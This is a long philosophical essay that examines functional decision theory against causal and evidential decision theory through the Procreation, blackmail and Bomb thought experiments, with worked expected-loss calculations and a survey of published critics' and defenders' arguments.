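Readers of *You're in Newcomb's Box* had discussed some of this in 2011. One of them, ArisKatsaris, imagined that Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. There might then be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris would still take the money, because he already knows which kind of person he is and his concern is for his own fate.

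Another commenter worked out a version in which evolution is the predictor and "predicts" that people will choose as their parents did. He assumed a 95% chance that a person does. But in this version she exists only because her parents took one box, so it is certain that they did, and Box B is full whatever she chooses. Most people will take one box because they resemble their parents, and the 5% who take both will leave with an extra $1,000.

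Someone replied that the same logic would recommend taking both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It does recommend that, and Schwarz and omnizoid accept the conclusion. The reply works only against people who would take just the million when they can see it, but would choose not to have children in Procreation.

These people can point to one difference between the cases. The agent with the transparent boxes might have seen an empty box, and her procedure has an output for that input too. She can therefore ask what she would want to do in each case. But nobody can learn that he does not exist, so the son in Procreation cannot think of his choice as part of a plan that also covers what he would do if he had never been conceived. This does not prove that he should take his existence as given, but if he does not, his reasoning can no longer be understood in the most natural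 way, as choosing such a plan.

### Counting people who might have existed

Artifax also argued that even if the father's choice only probably matches the son's, FDT makes the son more likely to exist, and so still does better. Schwarz prefers to judge a decision theory by its results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, and doesn't think average success across a population is the right test. He thinks FDT fails even that test in Procreation.

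One can check this by counting families. There are four kinds, since the father and the son each follow either FDT or CDT. Suppose there are 100 families of each kind, and that father and son face the same choice. Suppose also that FDT recommends having a child unless a man knows that his father followed CDT. One father in 100 does the opposite of what his theory recommends, while the sons always do what theirs recommends. The lives have the same values as before.

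| Father follows | Son follows | Sons who exist | Average value of a son's life | Total for sons | Total for fathers and sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | FDT | 99 | $100,000 | $9.9 million | $20.8 million |
| FDT | CDT | 99 | $1,000,000 | $99 million | $109.9 million |
| CDT | FDT | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1 million | $100.1 million |
| CDT | CDT | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1 million | $100.1 million |

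Schwarz is right about his original case. The number of sons depends only on the father's theory, and the father in that case probably followed FDT, so the fair test of the son's theory is to compare sons whose fathers followed FDT. Among these sons, those who follow CDT are ten times better off, both on average and in total. Counting the sons who never came to exist makes no difference, because each group has one.

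In Procreation* the father and the son always share a theory. The average life is still ten times better among sons who follow CDT, but the total for sons is almost ten times higher under FDT, because 99 of them exist instead of one. So there is a statistical sense in which FDT does better, if a son who never exists counts as having received nothing. But the fathers are worse off under FDT, and once they are included, the FDT families have $20.8 million in total and the CDT families have $100.1 million. FDT does better in total only if the family line runs for more than ten generations or the count leaves out the first father.

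Heighn also claims that the original case counts against CDT if the father follows CDT, because sons who follow FDT would then stay childless and be happy, while sons who follow CDT would almost certainly not exist. This seems mistaken, because a father who follows CDT almost never has a son, whatever theory the son would have followed, and the few sons who do exist are equally happy under either theory.

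### Whether never existing can be worse

In all these totals, a miserable life scores higher than never existing, as Schwarz's case requires. But many philosophers doubt that anyone can compare a person's life with that person never existing.

In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), John Broome argues that living cannot be better for a person than never having lived. If it were, never having lived would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for whom anything could have been worse. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepts that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, but thinks it can still be good for her. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue in *The Value of Existence* (2015) that existing can be better for a person who exists than never existing. They hold that this doesn't imply that never existing would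 have been worse for her, since she would not have been there to stand in that relation.

In *Genethics*, Heyd (1992) reports a long-standing scepticism about extending ethical theory to what he calls "genesis choices", which determine who comes to exist. Weinberg opens *Between Sisyphus's Rock and a Warm and Fuzzy Place* by asserting that no one needs to exist. If she is right, not creating a possible person leaves none of that person's needs unmet.

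A life can be worth having even if it isn't better than never existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses people whose existence is worth having but unavoidably flawed, because the only alternatives were to create nobody or to create someone else. Creating such a person sometimes seems wrong, but it is difficult to say why, because it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. The man in Procreation might agree that his life is worth having, whether or not it is miserable, and still deny that he would have lost anything if his father had stayed childless.

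His attachment to life does not settle the matter either. *Persons in Prospect*, a chapter on Parfit's views, explains that for Parfit what matters in survival is that someone in the future will be psychologically connected to and continuous with oneself. A man who fears death wants such a person to exist tomorrow, but this gives him no obvious reason to be troubled by a world in which he never existed. HonoredB notes in *You're in Newcomb's Box* that some people would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoredB is not one of them and considers the universe better with HonoredB in it.

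That is a preference about the universe, and it does not require existence to be better *for* anyone. Neither does the total view in population ethics, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holds that one should aim for the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever turns out to have it. This view leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. The line of fathers and sons is a small example. If the miserable life were worth only $1,000, the sum would still favour procreating once the line was longer than 1,000 men. Anyone who finds this conclusion hard to accept has a reason not to go by the sum, and so not to blame or credit FDT for what it recommends to someone who does.

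Schwarz can avoid most of this debate. Decision theory starts from what an agent prefers, and people can have preferences about worlds that don't contain them. A woman whose brother died might prefer that he had lived and she had never been born. The man in Schwarz's example only has to prefer a miserable existence to never existing. Broome's argument, if it is sound, shows that he can't justify this preference by saying that existing is better for him, but he may not think it needs justifying.

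He does need to say how strongly he prefers a miserable life to never existing. Suppose never existing has the value *n* instead of zero. The earlier condition for having the child, *pm* > *qh*, then becomes *p*(*m* − *n*) > *q*(*h* − *n*). If he is 90% sure that his father mirrored him, so that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.05 as in the earlier table, the two options are equal when *n* is $50,000. If *n* is higher, under FDT he should stay childless, even though he still prefers the miserable life to never existing. If he cannot put any value on never existing, the formula gives no recommendation.

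## Refusing to pay a blackmailer who has already made the threat

Schwarz's blackmail case avoids these difficulties, since everyone in it exists whatever the victim decides. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is thinking of demanding hush money. If she does, Donald can pay, or he can refuse and expose her. Exposing her would also make his indiscretion public, so both would suffer, and he would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so making the demand is in her interest. If she knew that Donald would expose her even though he would suffer too, she would leave him alone.

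Decision theorists have traditionally taken such cases to show that being irrational can be advantageous. Yudkowsky and Soares hold instead that refusing is rational. Schwarz finds this strange, and illustrates why with a smaller demand. Suppose the indiscretion would ruin you, and the blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay $1 once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He reads FDT as recommending refusal, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. He objects that the threat has already been made, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

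He specifies that the blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even someone who follows FDT could receive the threat. He also specifies that you are rationally certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not signal anything to future blackmailers.

The second clarification removes the usual reasons for refusing to pay. A blackmailer who gets $1 may come back for more, or tell her friends. These are consequences of paying, so a CDT agent may well refuse because of them. Such worries probably explain much of the ordinary conviction that one shouldn't give in to blackmail. Without these risks, a victim who refuses saves $1 but is ruined. Schwarz later told Heighn that he should not have called FDT's advice "insane" in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which he considers a tricky case, but he stood by the word for blackmail.

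### How large the demand must be

FDT does not recommend refusing every demand. Let *L* be the harm if the secret comes out and *d* the sum demanded, with *d* smaller than *L*. Let *a* be the chance that the victim receives a threat if his procedure outputs "pay", and *b* the chance if it outputs "refuse". Assume that the blackmailer always carries out her threat against someone who refuses and always keeps quiet if he pays. The expected losses are then:

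Loss(pay) = a · d

Loss(refuse) = b · L

FDT recommends refusing only if *bL* is less than *ad*, or equivalently, only if *b*/*a* is less than *d*/*L*. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the better the blackmailer has to be at sparing people who would refuse.

CDT and EDT agents don't need *a* or *b* to decide. They know the blackmailer has already made the threat, so they compare *d* with *L* and pay.

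Suppose the harm is $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. The output "refuse" then has an expected loss of $1,000, however much she demands.

| Demand | Expected loss from "pay" | Expected loss from "refuse" | FDT recommends | *b*/*a* below which FDT refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.99 | $1,000 | paying | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $1,000 | paying | 1 in 100 |
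| $10,000 | $9,900 | $1,000 | refusing | 1 in 10 |
| $99,000 | $98,010 | $1,000 | refusing | 99 in 100 |

So against this blackmailer, FDT recommends paying any demand up to about $1,010, and like CDT, it recommends paying the $1. FDT would recommend refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatened refusers less than a hundred-thousandth as often as payers.

In October 2022 James, the commenter who had also objected to Procreation, raised this point against Schwarz and called Schwarz's mistake "very concerning". James suspected that the example is persuasive because of the ratio of the payoffs, since giving up $99,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000 seems pointless, while giving up $1 seems obviously worthwhile. James argued that FDT also treats these cases differently if the blackmailer is fallible, and that it can be used to calculate how small a demand must be before one should pay it.

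Schwarz granted the point but replied that his objection needs only one possible blackmailer, highly but not perfectly reliable, against whom FDT recommends refusing. The wording of his post may explain some of the disagreement. The passage James quoted described the blackmailer only as not infallible, but the post now also describes her as extremely reliable, which the $1 version requires.

Both are right about the arithmetic, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already done a similar calculation. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a computer program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to both her and the victim unless the victim pays. Once the program is running, she cannot relent and stop it. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing has an expected loss of $900, and FDT recommends refusing. If she does so more than 0.1% of the time, FDT recommends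 paying.

Schwarz's $1 version is more demanding than it looks, because the victim's doubts about the blackmailer count as well as her actual errors. Suppose she is probably a perfect predictor, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she threatens everyone whose secrets she learns. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.001. Refusing has an expected loss of $100, so FDT recommends paying the dollar. FDT recommends refusing only if the victim is more than 99.999% sure that she doesn't threaten everyone, and it is hard to see what could make anyone that sure about a blackmailer.

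Omnizoid stipulates the required reliability in one version, where the blackmailer has only one chance in a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) of threatening someone who would not pay. Heighn, in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, accepts that FDT recommends refusing to pay the $1 and defends the advice on the grounds that a near-certain loss of $1 is much worse in expectation than one chance in a googol of losing $1,000,000. A commenter there thought this case and the bomb case seem forceful only because people cannot comprehend such large numbers.

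The objection also works with less extreme numbers. If the blackmailer demands $10,000 and is right 99% of the time, FDT recommends that a man who has received the threat lose $100,000 rather than pay, and a doubt of one in 1,000 about her methods doesn't change this. This sounds less absurd than accepting ruin to save a dollar, but many people would still think he should pay. Schwarz's demand of a dollar is the most vivid, but it leaves him open to James's reply, so a larger demand makes a better counterexample.

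### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

A blackmailer who threatens everyone doesn't use predictions, so *a* and *b* are both 1. The condition for refusing becomes *L* < *d*, and FDT recommends paying whenever CDT does. Heighn makes this point in the debate with omnizoid. The same holds if she picks one person in ten by lot, because *a* and *b* are then both 0.1 and still cancel out. FDT therefore has no general rule against paying blackmailers. It recommends refusing only when the output "refuse" would have made the threat less likely, by a large enough margin.

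James described fallibility as a chance that the blackmailer makes her threat without considering what the victim would do. This description has an odd consequence. Suppose the earlier blackmailer, who is probably a perfect predictor but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being someone who threatens everyone, demands $10,000. The output "pay" has an expected loss of $10,000, and the output "refuse" has an expected loss of only $100 (a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000), so FDT recommends refusing. Suppose also that Donald follows FDT, knows that he will refuse, and has received the letter. A perfect predictor would not have sent it to him, so he can conclude that this blackmailer threatens everyone and that his refusal had no influence on whether she would write. Under FDT, he would have paid if a reliable informant had told him this, but because he worked it out from his own refusal, he refuses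 and loses $100,000.

A defender can say that Donald's conclusion depends on his refusing. If his procedure output "pay", he could expect a letter from either kind of blackmailer, so receiving one would not be a sign that the blackmailer was indiscriminate. This is a consistent account of what FDT does, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks Donald should act on what he knows about the person threatening him.

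It can also be unclear whether a blackmailer has made a prediction. The Alignment Forum post *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* treats blackmail as a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and both do badly if neither does. In its example, if the victim gives in, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1. If the victim refuses, each loses 10. Whoever first commits to not backing down wins against a rational opponent, but if both have committed, both lose.

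Stormy might commit herself to threatening everyone, whatever their character, and carrying out every threat. If FDT agents pay such blackmailers, the commitment is profitable. But she presumably had a reason to expect a profit. If she relied on most people paying, and few of them follow FDT, Donald's output makes no difference to her plan, and under FDT he should pay. If all her potential victims follow FDT and she worked out what the theory recommends before she committed herself, the output "refuse" would have stopped her from making the commitment, and he should refuse. To apply FDT, he therefore needs to know both her policy and why she adopted it. James made a related demand of Schwarz, that anyone who says a blackmailer doesn't always predict correctly should also say what she does instead, and how often.

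### Followers of FDT who receive the threat anyway

Heighn first responded to the case in 2022, arguing that Schwarz's comparison between the theories is irrelevant because FDT agents never face the threat. Artifax had argued in 2019 that if the blackmailer is certain to know how her victims decide, anyone she threatens can be sure that he will not follow FDT.

This is a serious reply if the predictor is perfect. *b* is then zero, so nobody who follows FDT receives the threat, and Schwarz cannot point to an FDT agent who is ruined by refusing. But the way FDT evaluates the options is still peculiar. Schwarz notes in his referee report that the whole value of refusing then comes from scenarios in which the agent does not refuse, because nobody has threatened him. He concludes that FDT cannot be evaluating what would happen if the agent refused, since the agent does refuse in any such scenario.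 It must instead be evaluating what would happen if FDT recommended refusing.

Schwarz's blackmailer is not perfect, however, and once *b* is above zero, some followers of FDT receive threats. Suppose each agent has a secret whose exposure would cost them $100,000, and the blackmailer demands $10,000. With the error rates in the table, she threatens about 100 of 10,000 FDT agents and about 9,900 of 10,000 CDT agents. The threatened FDT agents refuse and lose $10 million in total, while the threatened CDT agents pay and lose $99 million. The average loss across all agents is $1,000 under FDT and $9,900 under CDT, but among those who receive a threat, it is $100,000 under FDT and $10,000 under CDT.

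The accurate reply is therefore that blackmailers rarely threaten FDT agents, and that on average this more than makes up for the agents' losses when they are threatened. Heighn moved to this position after Schwarz pointed out that his blackmailer was fallible. Heighn counted paying as a loss of 1 and refusing as a loss of 9, and calculated that FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is more than 90% accurate and paying if she is less accurate. The formula above gives the same result when *a* is her accuracy and *b* is her error rate.

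This is a good argument for wanting to be someone who refuses. But it doesn't give the hundred FDT agents who have received letters a reason to refuse, since the benefits of the policy have gone to the other 9,900. Some defenders reply here too that a person reading such a letter may be merely hypothetical. Critics such as omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, grant that it is good to be the kind of agent who refuses but hold that refusing is irrational.

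### Pride in place of FDT

Schwarz accepts that people who refuse blackmail have an apparent advantage, and that similar situations have probably come up often in human evolution. But he denies that evolution would have had to produce followers of FDT, because changing what people want can also make them refuse. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and Stormy will leave him alone if she knows what he is like. Schwarz points out that vengeful CDT agents therefore rarely face blackmail either. He says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

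The streak would have to be strong. Suppose not giving in is worth *v* dollars to Donald. Refusing then costs him *L* − *v* and paying costs him *d*, so he refuses only if *v* is greater than *L* − *d*. When the harm is $100,000 and the demand is $1, he must value his pride at more than $99,999 to refuse. If he values it at $60,000, he refuses only demands above $40,000, so a blackmailer who knows him well will ask for $39,000. An FDT agent facing the blackmailer in the table would refuse that demand but pay $1,000.

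Pride and FDT also lead to different choices when the blackmailer makes no predictions. A very proud man refuses her too and loses $100,000, although his character did nothing to prevent the threat. An FDT agent without such pride pays the dollar. However, the proud man is doing what he most wants to do in his situation. He loses as much money as an FDT agent who refuses, but he does not think he would have been better off paying.

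Pride also has an advantage over a mere resolution to refuse. Pruss (2015) points out that an agent able to adopt a policy of not paying blackmailers could drop it once the threat arrived, when dropping it would benefit him. He experiments with a simple model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function, lowering the utility of outcomes in which he breaks the commitment and leaving the others unchanged. In Donald's case, the penalty for breaking his word, like his pride, would have to be greater than *L* − *d*.

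Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, introduces the same problem with the doomsday machine from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks. After an attack, the Soviets would be better off if the device did not go off, so they would disable it if they could, and an enemy who foresaw this would not be deterred. They therefore built it to go off if anyone tampers with it, so that they could not change their minds. Strong pride would similarly keep Donald from paying. The machine, Donald's pride and a disposition to follow FDT all deter only people who know about them.

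For the evolutionary background, Schwarz refers readers to Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and to a chapter of Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998), which uses game theory to explain how human motives are structured. Skyrms's book discusses the ultimatum game, which is also the subject of *Fairness and commitment* (2014). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer is like refusing blackmail, since the second player gives up money to hurt someone who made an unwelcome proposal. People often do reject low offers in experiments, and Schwarz lists a wish to punish unfair offers among the things that real people care about.

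Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, treat such behaviour as central. They note that much research on human cooperation asks why people do not act selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma. They think it would be more informative to ask why people have not evolved to do whatever is best for them at each stage of a sequential game. They answer that being committed to doing something else helps.

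This supports Schwarz's claim that emotions can serve some of the purposes for which Yudkowsky and Soares want a new decision theory. It gives less support to the idea that evolution would produce someone who refuses in the exact case he describes. In *Games Social Animals Play*, a commentary on Skyrms's book, Kitcher (1999) argues that our ancestors would have played such games in front of others, who remembered what they saw and chose their allies accordingly. The payoff of rejecting a bad offer would then have included how others treated the animal afterwards, but Schwarz's second clarification rules out such benefits. Kitcher also suggests that a weak animal might do well to accept quite unfavourable offers, because others would then choose it as a partner more often. If he is right, selection could have favoured giving in for some animals and standing firm for others.

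Heighn objects that changing the utility function does not solve the problem. The payoffs are part of the case, so a Donald who enjoys ruining Stormy faces a different decision. If a program plays chess badly, one should improve the program, not redefine what counts as a winning position. Heighn adds that the changes look ad hoc, since the twin in the prisoner's dilemma has to care about her double, while Donald has to have pride. An FDT agent would do well under both the original and the new payoffs. James likewise objects that the proposal abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies, which leaves no standard for judging decision theories.

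Schwarz replied that such feelings are meant to change the decision problem. He wants an agent that does well for itself, and he thinks that in many realistic situations an agent with these feelings will do better than a purely selfish one.

The chess comparison doesn't work against Schwarz, because he says that a selfish Donald should pay and doesn't claim to have found him a better move. The proposal about pride answers the argument that refusing must be rational because people disposed to refuse do better. If some of those people follow CDT and refuse out of pride, their success is not evidence for FDT. Heighn is right that the proposal offers nothing to someone who has fixed preferences and no pride. Schwarz also allows that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes its advice correct.

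A commenter on omnizoid's post attributed the whole disagreement to preferences. On this view, an agent who refuses as FDT recommends behaves like someone who cares equally about every version of himself, including those who never receive a letter, while one who pays behaves like someone who cares only about the version he finds himself to be. Wei Dai thought this a fair point, but denied that it makes the dispute merely verbal. Heighn rejected it because FDT doesn't specify what an agent values and can be applied to any utility function. That is true of the theory as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. Different values alone also wouldn't lead an agent to refuse. A CDT agent who cared equally about all his possible selves would still pay once the letter had arrived, because refusing would not cause the blackmailer to spare any of the others. To refuse, he would also have to consider how his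 decision procedure determines outcomes in other situations, as FDT requires. But his values still matter, because refusing benefits versions of him who never receive a letter, and a selfish man who has received one may not care about them.

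## The Bomb case and the principle of guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a counterexample called Bomb, which resembles the blackmail case but has no blackmailer.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and she will certainly burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to see which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and nothing there if he expected her to take Left. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). He left her a note saying that he expected her to take Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

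The agent is also the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, but she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted. As with Schwarz's blackmail victim, she therefore can't improve her reputation or gain some later benefit by taking Left.

### What each theory recommends

CDT recommends Right, because the bomb is in Left whatever she does and burning to death is worse than losing $100. EDT also recommends Right, because she can see the bomb and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. If Left were closed and there were no note, an EDT agent would take Left, since taking it would be excellent evidence that it was empty.

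An FDT agent treats the bomb's presence as depending on what her decision procedure outputs. Let V be the dollar amount she would give up to avoid burning to death. If her procedure outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty, so she loses nothing. But with probability 10⁻²⁴ he erred and she burns, so her expected loss is V × 10⁻²⁴. If her procedure outputs "Right", she pays $100. FDT therefore recommends Left if V is below about $10²⁶.

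Nobody behaves as if their life were worth that much. For someone who values their life at $1,000,000, the expected loss from taking "Left" is 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, and people accept far greater risks of death to save a minute when crossing a road. Burning to death is terrible, but it would have to be 10²⁰ times worse than losing $1,000,000 to change the recommendation.

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn accepts both the calculation and the advice. Said Achmiz, who argued against the post in the comments, asked why anyone should put a finite value on their own life. Heighn answered that FDT would recommend Right to someone who valued their life infinitely, but that such a person could hardly use expected utility at all, because every action carries some chance of death.

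FDT would recommend Left even if the predictor were much less reliable. If V is $1,000,000, FDT recommends Left whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 predictions. The earlier condition for refusing blackmail gives the same threshold, with $100 as the demand and V as the harm.

The example doesn't need a bomb either. A commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that the example relies on a general difficulty with tiny chances of disaster, which has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, "Left" has an expected loss of $10 and "Right" an expected loss of $99. An FDT agent who finds the fine in Left therefore still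 takes Left, and pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. Her choice is much less shocking than taking the bomb, but she still knowingly chooses the worse of two outcomes.

### The argument from Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks this is a mistake whatever the stakes. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies to an agent who has no uncertainty about the state of the world or about how much utility each act would give her. Such an agent should choose the act that gives her the most. He considers this a constraint on any plausible decision theory, since someone who knows exactly what she will get from each option doesn't need a theory of expected utility to tell her which to take. Applied to Bomb, the argument is:

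1. An agent who is certain what each act will yield should take the act that yields most.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that she will burn to death if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right.
3. She would rather lose $100 than burn to death.
4. So she should take Right.
5. FDT recommends that she take Left.
6. So FDT is false.

CDT and EDT satisfy the principle because their formulas condition on what the agent observes. If her observations leave only one possible outcome for each act, the act's expected utility is the utility of that outcome. FDT's formula doesn't condition on her observations, so outcomes they rule out still count towards an act's expected utility.

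EDT also satisfies the principle, so it isn't quite right to complain, as some commenters did, that the principle judges FDT by the standards of CDT. The principle does assume that an agent should evaluate her acts in light of everything she knows. Supporters of FDT already deny this when they leave $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Anyone who agrees with them there has rejected the first premise before considering Bomb. She can still find the consequences in Bomb hard to accept, and for her the example has more force than the principle.

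Several commenters rejected the principle because of Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should not pay. But if she cares enough about keeping her word, the principle recommends paying. Achmiz said he would pay the driver but would not take Left in Bomb. He asked of an FDT agent who takes Left, "if you're so rational, why are you dead?", and argued that the cases differ because the hitchhiker has received her life in exchange for the money, while the agent in Bomb gets nothing for burning.

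### Whether the agent can be certain

The second premise is also open to question, because many philosophers hold that a rational person is never completely certain of an empirical fact, such as the presence of a bomb. MacAskill replies that if seeing the bomb makes its presence part of the agent's evidence, then she does have credence 1 in it, because on the usual view people are certain of their evidence. He adds that if she is only almost certain, one could replace Guaranteed Payoffs with a similar principle about near-certainty.

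He doesn't write out the second principle, but Bomb would satisfy any reasonable version of it. If V is $1,000,000, an agent who weighs her options by her current beliefs should take Right unless the chance that the bomb is real is below 1 in 10,000.

An agent who follows FDT might think the chance really is that low. She knows that she takes Left in such situations, so a real bomb should appear only once in a trillion trillion cases. A hallucination or a convincing fake is also unlikely, but either is far more likely than a real bomb. If these were the only possibilities, she could conclude that Left is harmless, and CDT would also permit taking it.

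The error rate could also be wrong. Achmiz argued that someone in this position should doubt the claims about the predictor long before she doubts the bomb in front of her. This seems right, because she can see the bomb, whereas it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. If the predictor is less reliable than she thought, the bomb is probably real. MacAskill can also stipulate that she is certain the bomb is real.

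Abram Demski, who worked on related theories at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in comments on a draft of MacAskill's post that a case like Bomb cannot be described without some uncertainty. If the predictor sometimes errs, his error rate is a probability that the agent starts with. If he never errs, an agent who takes Left could not have found a bomb there, so the case requires her to reason about a logically impossible choice.

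Demski is willing to accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who have no uncertainty even before they observe anything. If one box contains a bomb, the other costs $100 to take, and nobody has predicted the agent's choice, FDT recommends paying the fee. CDT and EDT treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but FDT does not, because in Bomb the agent's procedure also affected whether there would be a bomb.

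This explains why a supporter of FDT would want a narrower principle, but it doesn't show that MacAskill's principle fails to cover Bomb. His principle applies to an agent who is certain at the time of choosing, and by then the error rate no longer makes her unsure of anything. Demski would reply that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that held before she saw the bomb, which MacAskill denies.

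### What the simulated agent saw

FDT may not recommend Left. MacAskill writes that the predictor simulated the agent, but he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and FDT's advice depends on this.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. Her decision procedure then received the input "no bomb", while the real agent's receives "bomb". A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* compared this to pressing different buttons on two calculators of the same type. The prediction depends only on the procedure's output for "no bomb". On this reading, Bomb is not a counterexample to FDT, because an FDT agent should take Left when it is empty and Right when she sees a bomb. If she does see one, the predictor has made his one error in a trillion trillion, and she pays the $100 and lives.

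Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw a bomb. Then both runs of the procedure had the same input and, unless the predictor erred, the same output. The earlier calculation applies, and FDT recommends Left.

Comparing whole policies makes the difference clearer. A policy fixes a choice both for an agent who sees an empty Left box and for one who sees a bomb in it. The table gives each policy's approximate expected loss when V is $1,000,000.

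| If Left is empty | If Left holds a bomb | Expected loss if the simulation saw no bomb | Expected loss if the simulation saw a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars |
| Take Left | Take Right | 10⁻²² dollars | $100 |
| Take Right | Take Left | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Take Right | Take Right | $100 | $100 |

Most people would choose the policy in the second row. It is best if the simulated agent saw no bomb, but it costs $100 if the simulated agent saw a bomb, because the predictor sees that the agent would pay and so places the bomb.

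An FDT agent who doesn't know what the simulation saw will nearly always take Left. The sensible policy of taking Right when Left contains a bomb has an expected loss of about *p* × $100, where *p* is the chance that the predictor would leave a bomb for someone with that policy. Heighn calculated in the comments that always taking Left is better once *p* is greater than 10⁻²⁰. So the ambiguity in MacAskill's description helps FDT only if the agent is almost completely sure that the simulation saw no bomb. This assumes that she is equally sure of the error rate.

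Commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a later defence of the theory, disagreed in a similar way. One thought the correct choice depends on exactly what the predictor forecast. If he forecast that the agent would take Right whatever note she read, he was wrong about her, and she should take Right. If he forecast that she would take Right after reading that Left holds a bomb, she should take Left to influence that forecast. Another commenter said MacAskill had analysed a problem without a note and then applied the result to a problem with one. A note gives the decision procedure a new input, so one has to work out FDT's recommendation again.

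### Why the note causes trouble

A predictor who forecasts only what the agent will actually do cannot leave her an informative note, so it is hard to understand the prediction in this case as such a forecast. To simulate her choice faithfully, he has to show the simulated agent the same note that the real agent will read, so he must write it before he runs the simulation. But he decides whether to plant the bomb only after he sees the result, so that note can't tell the agent whether there is a bomb. If he writes the note afterwards, it can be informative, but the simulated agent will not have read it.

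A contrary agent always does the opposite of what the note predicts, so a predictor who always leaves her a truthful note about his forecast will be wrong about her every time. A commenter on the 2025 post calculated that he could leave her such a note in at most one in a trillion trillion cases without exceeding his error rate.

An agent who follows the policy in the second row of the table causes the opposite problem. She takes Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb, so either forecast would come true. Soares pointed out in a comment on Heighn's post that MacAskill doesn't specify which forecast the predictor would then make. If he plants a bomb only for people who would take Right even when Left is empty, an FDT agent who sees a bomb has no reason to take Left. She has a reason only if he plants one whenever a forecast of Right would come true.

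For FDT to recommend Left, the predictor must forecast what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, even though she may never see one. A July 2026 restatement of the case, called Bomb*, makes this explicit. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see a bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, which would cover her living room in glitter and take her hours to clean up. The predictor forecast which box she would take if she saw a bomb in Left. If he expected her to take Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if he expected her to take Left, he did not. He errs in this situation once in a trillion trillion times.

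Bomb* has no note, and it is clear what the predictor had to forecast. FDT recommends Left unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Bomb* also leaves out the simulation, so the agent has less reason to suspect that she is a simulation. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested similarly changing the original Bomb case so that the predictor analyses the agent's brain, and thought that FDT would still recommend Left.

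The change makes it harder to explain how anyone could know the predictor is reliable. People who would take Left on seeing a bomb almost never see one, so nobody can check the predictor's forecasts about them. The forecasts people can check are mostly about those who saw a bomb and took Right. But someone who always predicted "Right" and put a bomb in every Left box would also have an excellent record, because nearly everyone who saw the bomb would take Right and clean up glitter rather than burn. Achmiz raised the same problem about transparent boxes of money, where it is hard to tell whether the predictor is perfect or people simply take whatever looks best.

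If the man plants bombs for everyone, FDT recommends Right, just as it recommends paying a blackmailer who threatens everyone. If the cleaning is as bad as losing $100 and V is $1,000,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that he plants bombs for everyone is enough to make Right the better output. So a critic again needs the agent to be extremely confident about someone else's methods. The critic can stipulate that she has good reason to be, perhaps because she has studied how the predictor works, but a long record of success would not justify that much confidence.

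### Waking up

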